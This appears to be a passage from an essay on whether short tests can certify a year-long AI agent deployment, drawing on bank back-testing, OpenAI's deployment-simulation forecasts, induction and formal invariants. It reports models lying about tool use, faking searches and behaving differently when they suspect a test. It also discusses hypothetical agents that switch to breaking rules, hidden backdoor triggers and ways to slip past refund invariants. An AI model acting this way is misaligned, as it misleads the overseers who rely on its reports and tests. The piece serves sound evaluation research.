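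The Basel test has many observations because each forecast covers only one day. In 1996, the capital requirement was based on possible losses over ten days, but the Committee thought a ten-day back-test was unlikely to be meaningful because banks change their positions too much in that time. A trading year also has only 25 separate ten-day periods, and a bank would expect 0.25 exceptions in them. An operator who wanted 250 independent tests of a year-long forecast would need 250 deployments that had each run for a year.

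### Counting exceptions and looking for clusters

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal test of the number of exceptions. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives the formula. For x exceptions in T days and a promised rate α, the test statistic is

K = 2 ln { [(1 − x/T)/(1 − α)]ᵀ⁻ˣ × [(x/T)/α]ˣ }.

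K compares how probable the record is at the observed rate with how probable it is at the promised rate. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as the observed rate moves above or below the promised one. If the model is correct, K exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For a promised rate of 1% over 250 days, four exceptions give K = 0.8, six give 3.6, seven give 5.5 and ten give 13, so an analyst using this threshold would reject the model at seven or more exceptions.

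Even this test misses many bad models. If a bank's 99% limit really covers only 97% of days, the test detects the problem about 65% of the time with a year of data, according to Campbell. With two years of data, this rises to about 90%. If profits and losses are normally distributed, a limit that covers only 97% of days is about 20% too low.

Counting exceptions also ignores when they happen. A bank with four exceptions in a year is in the green zone, even if all four come on consecutive days. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, introduced a framework that also tests whether exceptions cluster. The analyst sorts each pair of neighbouring days into a table. For four consecutive exceptions in the middle of a year of 250 days, the table is:

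| | Exception the next day | No exception the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After an exception | 3 | 1 |
| After a day without one | 1 | 244 |

If exceptions were independent, they would be equally likely after a day with an exception and after a day without one. Here the rates are 75% and 0.4%. Comparing them with a test like Kupiec's gives a value of about 23, against the same threshold of 3.84. This is very strong evidence of clustering, although K for the same year is only 0.8.

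This version of the test checks only neighbouring days, so it can miss exceptions that recur a week apart. Another test uses the time between exceptions. In one comparison that Campbell cites, it identified a faulty model 46% of the time, while the test of neighbouring days did so 28% of the time.

Clustering was a serious problem at real banks. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates not significantly different from 1%. But the exceptions were clustered at every bank, and almost all of them occurred during the crisis, which the study dates from June 2007.

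The banks' limits adjusted too slowly because most banks calculated them from a window of past market data that averaged about three years, so calm years still had a large influence when the crisis began. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated limits that reacted faster to recent swings in each bank's profits. Losses still exceeded these limits too often during the crisis, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own limits, and the exceptions did not cluster.

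An operator who checks only the yearly total of violations could make the same mistake. To support a claim that the rate stays below a limit throughout the year, the operator would also need to test whether violations cluster.

### The best of many back-tests

A back-test can also look good because the analyst tried many methods and kept the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how easily this happens with investment strategies. They measure success by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. Suppose that N independent strategies have no skill at all, so their true Sharpe ratios are zero. When an analyst tests them on y years of data, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one is approximately

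[(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y,

where Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577.

With ten strategies and one year of data, the best strategy's expected Sharpe ratio in the back-test is 1.57, so it looks profitable even though its expected future Sharpe ratio is zero. More data reduces the problem but does not remove it. With five years, trying 45 strategies is enough to raise the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1.

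Setting aside part of the data does not solve this, because the usual check on the reserved data does not account for how many strategies the analyst tried. The analyst may also have seen the reserved data before. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report the number of attempts, so investors cannot judge the result.

The same problem would affect a search for early warning signs in agents. Suppose an operator has records of ten completed deployments and tests 50 possible warning signs, from forgotten instructions to the length of the agent's notes. Even if the signs are all unrelated to later violations and independent of one another, the best will show a correlation of about 0.7 with violations. The operator would have to report all 50 attempts to let others judge the result.

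### When a back-test is informative

A back-test gives useful evidence about a long deployment if it meets the following conditions.

- The forecasts are frozen, meaning that the forecaster fixes them before anyone looks at the outcomes. The safest way is to publish them in advance. Bailey and colleagues describe two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. Hiding part of an old record is weaker, because an analyst who remembers a bad month may choose a method that happens to predict it. An operator could give an outside reviewer a dated forecast at the end of each test month, along with the code that produced it.

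- The past periods are independent. Banks repeat the Basel count every quarter using the last twelve months, so two successive counts share nine months of data. The 17 climate projections were all tests against the warming of one planet, and the five US banks went through the same crisis. The Basel Committee recognises that a sudden change in the markets can cause many exceptions for a single reason. Ten agents that run on the same model during the same year similarly provide fewer than ten independent tests.

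- The method beats a naive forecast at the distance that matters. Good results one month ahead do not show that a method can predict a year ahead. The record must also contain some change, because if the violation rate stayed level throughout, the no-change forecast would be hard to beat and the comparison would reveal little about the method.

- The past contains the kind of change that the operator fears. Before the crisis, the five US banks had almost no exceptions, and their limits were on average about twice as high as they needed to be. A back-test in 2006 would have suggested that the models were too cautious, but within two years they were underestimating the risk. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the limits became too cautious again after the crisis. For the agent in the running example, the records would need to include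 a busy season, a change of model and many months of accumulated notes. Two years of records from an agent that forgot every customer overnight would not test a forecast about one that keeps notes.

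## Back-tests of forecasts about AI behaviour

OpenAI has tested forecasts about its own models in a similar way. Before releasing a new ChatGPT model, it takes users' conversations with the previous one, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply breaks a rule. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) calls this deployment simulation. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model. The paper compares the forecasts for three models with the models' later behaviour.

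### How deployment simulation works

The researchers start with a uniform random sample of messages that users sent to the old model, and cut off each conversation after the sampled message. The new model then writes one reply to each, in conditions as close as possible to live service. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, a grader (another language model with a fixed prompt) judges whether each reply shows it. The forecast for that kind is the share of replies that show it. The researchers freeze the forecasts and the graders, and after the release they run the same graders on a sample of the new model's real conversations.

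The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the versions that reason before answering. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, such as hateful content, inventing tool output, and claiming to have finished work the model had not done. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies.

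Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents and traffic from software that other companies build on the models. The customer-service agent in the running example probably belongs to one of these groups, so the results do not directly cover agents like it.

### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses difficult prompts, which are real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI was already using these prompts before releases. The other method is to assume that each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model.

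The difficult prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of failure, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored perfectly on the prompts, so they predicted no change.

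For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, which is close to guessing. A developer does not know before a release which changes will be large, so the totals, 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the prompts, are a fairer guide to how far to trust a forecast.

### Predicting the rate

Across 60 forecasts for the three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

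These figures are less impressive when compared with the no-change forecast. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and both methods have a median error of about 1.5. Some failures are consistently a hundred times as common as others from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will have a high correlation. The table gives some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

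| Failure | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low. The no-change forecast was off by a factor of about five at worst.

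An error of that size could easily reverse a decision. For the agent in the running example, a forecast of 1.7 serious violations per 100,000 cases would mean about six in the year, well within the limit of 36. The real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would mean about 128.

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count. If K of N replies show a failure and the forecast rate is p, the score is

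L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 11 of 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse. The average depends heavily on a few common failures. Without fabricated facts, it would favour the simulation, and without lying about tools, it would favour the no-change forecast much more strongly. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that either method is better overall.

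The simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This difference is partly expected, because the no-change forecast is always close when rates change little. But developers most need advance warning of the large changes.

OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but according to the paper's appendix, the researchers filed two sets. They filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed the second on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found errors in the figures for both simpler methods, and correcting them made the simulation look worse by comparison. The table shows how often chance alone would produce an advantage at least as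 large as the one observed.

| Version | Against difficult prompts | Against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 13% | 64% |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.6% | 20% |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after the corrections | 4.7% | 66% |

The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method because nobody had seen the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

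### Separating replay errors from changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from live service, or because users send the new model different messages. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(new → old) be the failure rate when the new model replies to the old model's conversations, r(new → new) the rate when it replies to its own, and r(new) its real rate. Then

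r(new → old) / r(new) = [r(new → old) / r(new → new)] × [r(new → new) / r(new)].

The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the replay software are the same in both rates. The second measures how far the replay differs from live service. Suppose a failure's real rate is 40 per 100,000, and the replay gives 10 on the new model's conversations and 20 on the old model's. The replay software cuts the rate to a quarter of its real value, and using the older conversations doubles it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the real rate.

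The replay software caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in July, repeats this check with GPT-5.5. The replayed and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. The card also makes new forecasts, such as that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce harassing content in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies.

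However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The same could easily happen to a year-long forecast, since a developer is likely to improve its graders several times during the year. To keep the forecast testable, the developer would have to store the transcripts and the old grader, or apply one new grader to every month's transcripts.

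### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found the behaviour in their audit, so the audit would have alerted them before the release. The replay can reveal behaviour that the old model never showed, because the new model writes the reply.

For the audit to find a new kind of failure in GPT-5.4 reliably, the failure would have to occur in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations. This calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit notices any kind with at least ten examples among about 700,000 conversations. At that rate, a failure would produce 20 examples on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The chance of missing at least one of the ten kinds is then at most 5%.

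The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. If the audit is as sensitive as assumed, this supports the claim that no unlisted kind of misalignment was more common than about one in 35,000 replies. Finding one fairly common behaviour in GPT-5.1 is limited evidence of that sensitivity. OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling methods like those described earlier for tail risks.

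### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in service, and the forecast of its misbehaviour would then be too low. Williams and colleagues looked for such suspicion in three ways. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each of GPT-5.2's conversations as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any mention of how others might grade or monitor it.

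| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

The copy usually recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replaying real conversations therefore largely removes the signs of a test for ordinary chat.

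Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

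Newer models may detect tests more often. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replayed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so 0.76% is only a rough baseline for Astra.

This makes Astra's good result harder to interpret. A monitor flagged 34 of its replays for serious misalignment, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. After excluding tasks where either model showed signs of suspecting a test, OpenAI still found 57% fewer flags for Astra. But that check excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the next version's system card, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

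A model can also become suspicious in live use. When a commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked what prompts this suspicion, the reply mentioned tool errors and files that changed unexpectedly. A simulation whose tools never fail would leave out these situations.

### How far the forecasts reach in time

The GPT-5.4 forecasts tested whether OpenAI could predict a new model's behaviour over two weeks, from day 7 to day 21 after release, but the operator in the running example wants to predict behaviour over a year.

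Williams and colleagues also looked at how failure rates changed from week to week within a single model's deployment. The typical failure's rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models, but the rates that varied most did so more between models. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during their deployments, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the weekly variation. Chance also contributes, because a failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in only one or two of the roughly 14,000 conversations in GPT-5's average weekly sample.

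Even so, the result should worry an operator who plans to rely on one clean month. If such variation can occur within a few weeks under an unchanged model name, a later month may differ considerably from the test month. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying the most recent conversations may be best, although older ones would cover more seasons.

Williams and colleagues also used newer models to replay 100,000 much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons.

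WildChat's volunteers may differ from typical ChatGPT users as well as from today's users, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. A fairly small loss of accuracy over two or three years therefore may not mean that the way people use chatbots changes slowly. The average also hides large differences between kinds of failure. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found forecast errors about 37 times as large for failures connected with agents' work, such as inventing tool results, as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles a long task.

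Even a perfect replay of recent conversations would miss the gradual changes that an agent's own memory can cause. A replay measures how the new model responds in a state that the old model helped to create. For example, an operator could test how a new model uses the notes that an older agent had written over a year, but the new model might have written better or worse notes itself.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. This is a reason to simulate only one turn when predicting the next reply in a chat, but it gives little information about an agent whose notes grow over thousands of cases.

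### A back-test that covers a whole year

*In Search of Lost Time*, an essay on trust in AI, proposes a version of rolling-origin evaluation in which the evaluator trains the system itself on a dated record of its interactions up to each origin. Its main concern is whether a system that earns money from attention will gradually make its users dependent on it, a change that a short test could easily miss.

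A similar record could test the forecast that the operator in the running example needs. Suppose 60 companies have each run a customer-service agent for a year. An independent body holds the records and gives forecasters only the first month of each, plus complete records of older deployments that ended before these began. The forecasters predict the failure rate in each of months 2 to 12 and give an upper limit that they expect the rate to stay within all year. The body then opens the remaining months and compares the outcomes with both the forecasts and the assumption that the first month's rate would continue.

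Sixty deployments would barely be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the limits hold in at least 95% of deployments. By the formula behind the rule of three, this requires 59 deployments that all finish the year without exceeding their limits. With ten successful deployments and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. The same number of deployments would provide less evidence if they shared a model.

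Serious violations are too rare for a month-by-month comparison, so the forecasters would do better to predict a common failure, such as forgotten instructions, or to estimate the probability of a violation in each case from repeated runs. One grader should judge the transcripts from all months in random order, without seeing the dates, so that a change in grading is not mistaken for a change in the agent.

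Replays could then show why the rate changed. The body would pair the requests from the first and last months with the notes from each of those months, and run the same model on all four combinations. The table gives an invented example, in forgotten instructions per 1,000 cases.

| | Notes from month 1 | Notes from month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from month 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests from month 12 | 15 | 30 |

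Here the newer requests raise the rate by half and the older agent's accumulated notes double it, which together account for the threefold increase. If the last figure were 60, the requests and the notes would be making each other's effects worse, and a tester who varied only one at a time would miss this. The replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations can also be used to check the method. If the replayed rate for month 12 differs from the rate in service, the replay is at fault.

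A back-test needs a random sample of transcripts from every month, regular copies of the agents' notes and files, and a dated list of changes to models, instructions and tools. It also needs the original models, which developers may have since withdrawn. Deployments that ended early have to stay in the data. If operators switched off the worst agents after four months and the certifying body left them out, the remaining records would make long deployments look safer than they are.

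No single party is likely to have all of this. The developer has the model and may have the transcripts, while the operator has the customer database, the complaints and often the agent's notes. These notes are harder to publish than single chats because they contain personal data from many customers. Forecasters could instead send their programs to whoever holds the data and receive only the scores. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to help create public collections of long interactions that involve tool use and span several sessions, and to check these collections against private data.

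Rapid model turnover is another obstacle. In the data that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5's conversations cover 14 weeks, GPT-5.2's about seven and GPT-5.1's only four. OpenAI could start with a smaller back-test, using GPT-5's first four weeks to predict the next ten. That would test how accurate a forecast remains as traffic changes, but it would reveal little about the effect of accumulated notes. OpenAI employees' coding sessions look more promising for studying that effect. Williams and colleagues had snapshots of the code from about 120,000 of these sessions. If OpenAI can link successive sessions on the same project, it could test whether behaviour in a project's first month predicts behaviour in later months.

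## What must be assumed for a short window to suffice

Even a successful back-test supports a forecast only if the next deployment resembles the earlier ones. The other methods need similar assumptions, such as a constant failure rate or a tail that stays straight beyond the observed data. A short proof shows that testing alone can never remove the need for such assumptions.

### Two agents with the same test record

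Suppose a steady agent follows its rules in every case. A switching agent behaves in exactly the same way for its first 30,000 cases, but from then on it pays any refund that a customer asks for. Let T be everything the operator records about an agent's behaviour during the test. Because the two agents behave alike throughout, any given record is equally likely to come from either:

P(T | steady) = P(T | switching).

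The operator's decision depends only on T, so a procedure that approves the steady agent 95% of the time also approves the switching agent 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem,

P(switching | T) / P(steady | T) = P(switching) / P(steady).

If the operator thought before the test that a switching agent was a thousand times less likely than a steady one, the test does not change that ratio. A longer test would catch this agent, but not one that switches the day after the longer test ends. A system can also switch without anyone having designed it to, as the Boeing 787's generators could when a counter overflowed.

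The argument applies only to evidence from behaviour. An engineer could have found the counter by reading the generators' code, but nobody can yet read a language model that way.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the argument to conditions that are rare in the test but common in service. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, δ the share in service, and L the extra loss when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, all m test inputs miss the condition, and a safe model and an unsafe one then give the same results. For at least one of the two models, the tester's estimate of the loss in service will be wrong by an average of at least

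(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

When both models produce the same test results, the tester has to give them the same estimate. Their true values differ by δL, so the estimate cannot be close to both.

Suppose a new kind of request makes up one in 100,000 test cases but one in ten cases in service, and the unsafe agent breaks a rule on every such request. After 30,000 test cases, the average error is still at least 1.9 percentage points, about 185 times the operator's limit of one violation per 10,000 cases.

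Choosing the test inputs cleverly does not help in the worst case, where the dangerous inputs are scattered at random. Srivastava also proves, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that people with a secret key can produce a trigger that no tester without the key could find in a feasible time. These results limit what black-box testing can rule out, but they do not show that real models contain such triggers.

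A probe that reads the model's internal state might detect when the condition is active. If the probe is right 95% of the time, both when the condition is active and when it isn't, then by Srivastava's formula about 1.2 million samples are enough to estimate the loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But the formula requires that many samples from service as well as from the test, and the operator has none from service before release.

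### Hume, Goodman and the melting point of wax

In 1739, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, the inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. An operator who points out that test months have always predicted the following year well is still assuming that this past pattern will continue.

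One attempted answer starts from the fact that most large samples resemble the population they come from. Critics object that the argument requires a random sample, and even its defenders accept that it fails if there is reason to think the sampling favours some members. A test before release always favours the start of an agent's life, so it is never a random sample of the 395 days.

In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman added that the same observations can fit conflicting patterns. He called an object "grue" if it is green when observed before some time t, and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen before t is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first seen later. The operator's 30,000 clean cases likewise fit both "follows its rules" and "follows its rules until day 30 and ignores them afterwards".

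*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) argues that facts about the things sampled justify an inference from those samples, which is useful for certification. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can safely infer that all samples do, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. It would be reckless to infer that all wax melts at 91 °C because some samples do, since "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Testing more samples of wax would not supply a fact like the one about elements. Norton concludes that "All induction is local", and that we judge the risk of an inference by checking the facts behind it. Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

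Those facts rest on further inferences, which also need support. Norton thinks this chain ends harmlessly, but Henderson notes that other philosophers think the sceptic's objection still stands. An operator does not have to settle the dispute, because some premises clearly have better support than others. Engineers can read the code of a rule that blocks large refunds, and they know a lot about how such code behaves when nobody edits it. The agent is more like wax in this respect, because nobody has comparable knowledge to support the premise that a model with a year of notes will treat requests as it did in its first month.

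Norton also discusses severe tests, which a false hypothesis would very probably fail. The operator's one-month test is a severe test of the claim that the agent commits fewer than one violation per 1,000 cases from the start, because it would almost certainly catch a worse agent. But it does not test whether the agent will change on day 31.

### A process that forgets its past

If an agent's behaviour is stationary and the effects of any disturbance fade quickly, a month can be representative of a year. Mathematicians measure the speed of forgetting by the mixing time. Let π be the long-run distribution of the agent's state, and Pᵗ(s, ·) its distribution t days after starting in state s. The mixing time is

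t_mix = min { t : maxₛ ‖Pᵗ(s, ·) − π‖ ≤ 1/4 },

where ‖ ‖ is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. In other words, it is how long we have to wait until the starting state makes little difference, whatever that state was.

Suppose an agent's notes are either in order or muddled each day, and that their state depends only on their state the day before. The table compares two such agents, both starting with their notes in order.

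| | Fast mixing | Slow mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that notes in order become muddled the next day | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance that muddled notes are in order the next day | 45% | 0.45% |
| Share of muddled days in the long run | 10% | 10% |
| Mixing time | 2 days | 256 days |
| Chance that a 30-day test contains no muddled day | 21% | 98.5% |

A test of the slow agent will probably show nothing wrong, but its notes will be muddled for about 20 days of the following year on average. A month without a muddled day is more than four times as likely to have come from the slow agent as from the fast one. Even with the fast agent, consecutive days resemble each other, so a month gives only about as much information on the share of muddled days as ten independent days would.

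The operator can look for slow mixing by starting some copies of the agent with badly muddled notes. If these copies behave like the others within a few days, the agent probably forgets its starting state quickly, at least for the states the operator tried. But an agent whose notes keep growing never returns to an earlier state, so it may have no long-run distribution.

### Starting again from a known state

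An operator can also reset the agent regularly. If the software restores the same notes, files and settings every night, each day of the year starts in the same state as each day of the test, so no fault inside the agent can build up for longer than a day.

Resets also make parallel testing much more useful. A hundred copies tested for 30 days give 3,000 days, each as good a sample of the agent's internal behaviour as a day in month 11. If none of those days contains a violation, and the days are independent, we can be 95% confident that violations occur on fewer than 0.1% of days, or less than one day in two years. The same result from one copy tested for 30 days would only show, with the same confidence, that violations occur on fewer than about 35 days a year.

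The reset has to restore everything that affects behaviour. If it clears the agent's notes but leaves a message board that agents share, a cheat posted there in March can still influence them in June. The interval between resets also has to be much shorter than the test, because a 30-day test with monthly resets contains only one cycle.

Erasing the agent's memory every night also removes useful memories. The agent could not handle a six-week dispute, for example, if it kept forgetting the customer. The operator could keep a short record of each dispute and erase the rest, but would then have to test the agent with records at every stage of a dispute.

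### Conditions that every step preserves

An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the payment software accepts a refund above $500 only with a supervisor's approval. Consider the condition

I: every refund above $500 in the ledger has an approval.

The ledger is empty at the start, so I holds. If I holds before a payment, it still holds afterwards, because the software either rejects the payment, records a payment of at most $500, or records a larger payment with an approval. By induction, I holds after any number of payments, so the proof does not depend on the length of the deployment.

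The same reasoning can find slow faults. An engineer who tried to prove that the counter in the 787's generators never exceeds its limit would have seen the proof fail, without running the generators. The condition is true at the start, but when the counter reaches its limit, the next step makes it false. With a forced restart every 120 days, the condition "the unit has run for at most 120 days since its last restart" stays true at every step.

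An invariant can hold without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent. If the agent can write to the file of approvals, it can add a false one without violating I, so the engineers must also prove that only a supervisor's login can create an approval. The agent could also split a $600 refund into three $200 payments, which I permits. A better invariant would limit each customer's total refunds.

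### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a similar idea for systems that move continuously, such as vehicles, or that combine continuous movement with sudden jumps. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state x that meets three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
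- Wherever B(x) = 0, the system's motion does not increase B.

B starts at or below zero and cannot rise above zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This argument does not require calculating where the system will be at any particular time.

The last condition needs to be slightly stronger. Suppose an object moves at constant speed from x = −1 towards an unsafe point at x = 1, and let B(x) = x³. At x = 0, the rate at which B changes is zero, so all three conditions hold, but the object still reaches the unsafe point. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) rules this out by requiring B to decrease wherever B = 0.

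For a system that changes in steps, it is enough that no step takes B from zero or below to above zero. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which B never rises. It also describes a relaxed version that allows small rises as long as B does not rise overall across any k steps.

An example shows how one step can settle what a month of testing cannot. Suppose the agent's software lets it add at most 50 notes a day and deletes 1% of the existing notes each night before the new ones go in. The agent starts with no notes, and its memory fails above 6,000. If x is the number of notes today, tomorrow's number is at most 0.99x + 50. Take B(x) = x − 5,000. When x is at most 5,000, tomorrow's number is at most

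0.99 × 5,000 + 50 = 5,000,

so the number of notes can never exceed 5,000. In a 30-day test at the maximum rate, the operator would see it climb to about 1,300 and still rise by 37 a day. A straight line through those last days would predict about 14,800 notes at the end of the year and a memory failure long before then.

For systems that are partly random, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* uses a certificate, a function B of the system's state, to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In a common version, B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never rises on average as the system runs. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B's starting value.

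A bound on the chance of failure over unlimited time is useful only if the risk falls toward zero. The method in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) searches for an exponentially shrinking bound on the chance of late failures, which leaves only a finite early period to check. In one example, that period was six time units long and the bound on failure within it was 19.6%. An agent with a constant violation rate, however low, will eventually commit a violation, so the best possible bound over unlimited time is 100%.

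### Why proofs reach limits more easily than judgement

To prove something similar about an agent's own decisions, engineers would need a tractable description of how the model responds to every possible request and set of notes. They would also need an exact definition of failure, such as "a refund above $500 without approval" rather than "an unfair answer to a complaint". Prajna and Jadbabaie write that certificates are generally hard to find, and that even checking a proposed one is hard. Their practical method is designed for systems that polynomials can describe, and language models are very different from those systems.

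A proof can avoid this difficulty by assuming nothing about the model. Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem holds for every disturbance, such as a gust of wind, within a stated range. *Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI model similarly, as something that may choose any available action. Its proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the starting state is safe and that every step keeps it safe. The proof does not depend on the model, its prompts or its training, so it would remain valid if the operator replaced the model in month three.

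A proof's guarantee depends on the policy being the right one, the proof tools being correct, and every real effect passing through the interface that the proof describes. If a customer-service agent can also get a refund paid by emailing someone in the finance department, a proof about the payment software does not cover that refund.

*PerMIT* (2026) applies such proofs to an agent's long-term memory, one of the main sources of drift. The proof checker Lean has verified the paper's theorems about a mathematical model of the memory, and at least one of them holds from any state that satisfies the invariant, not just from an empty store. The paper argues in ordinary prose that this model matches the system it describes, but Lean does not check that argument.

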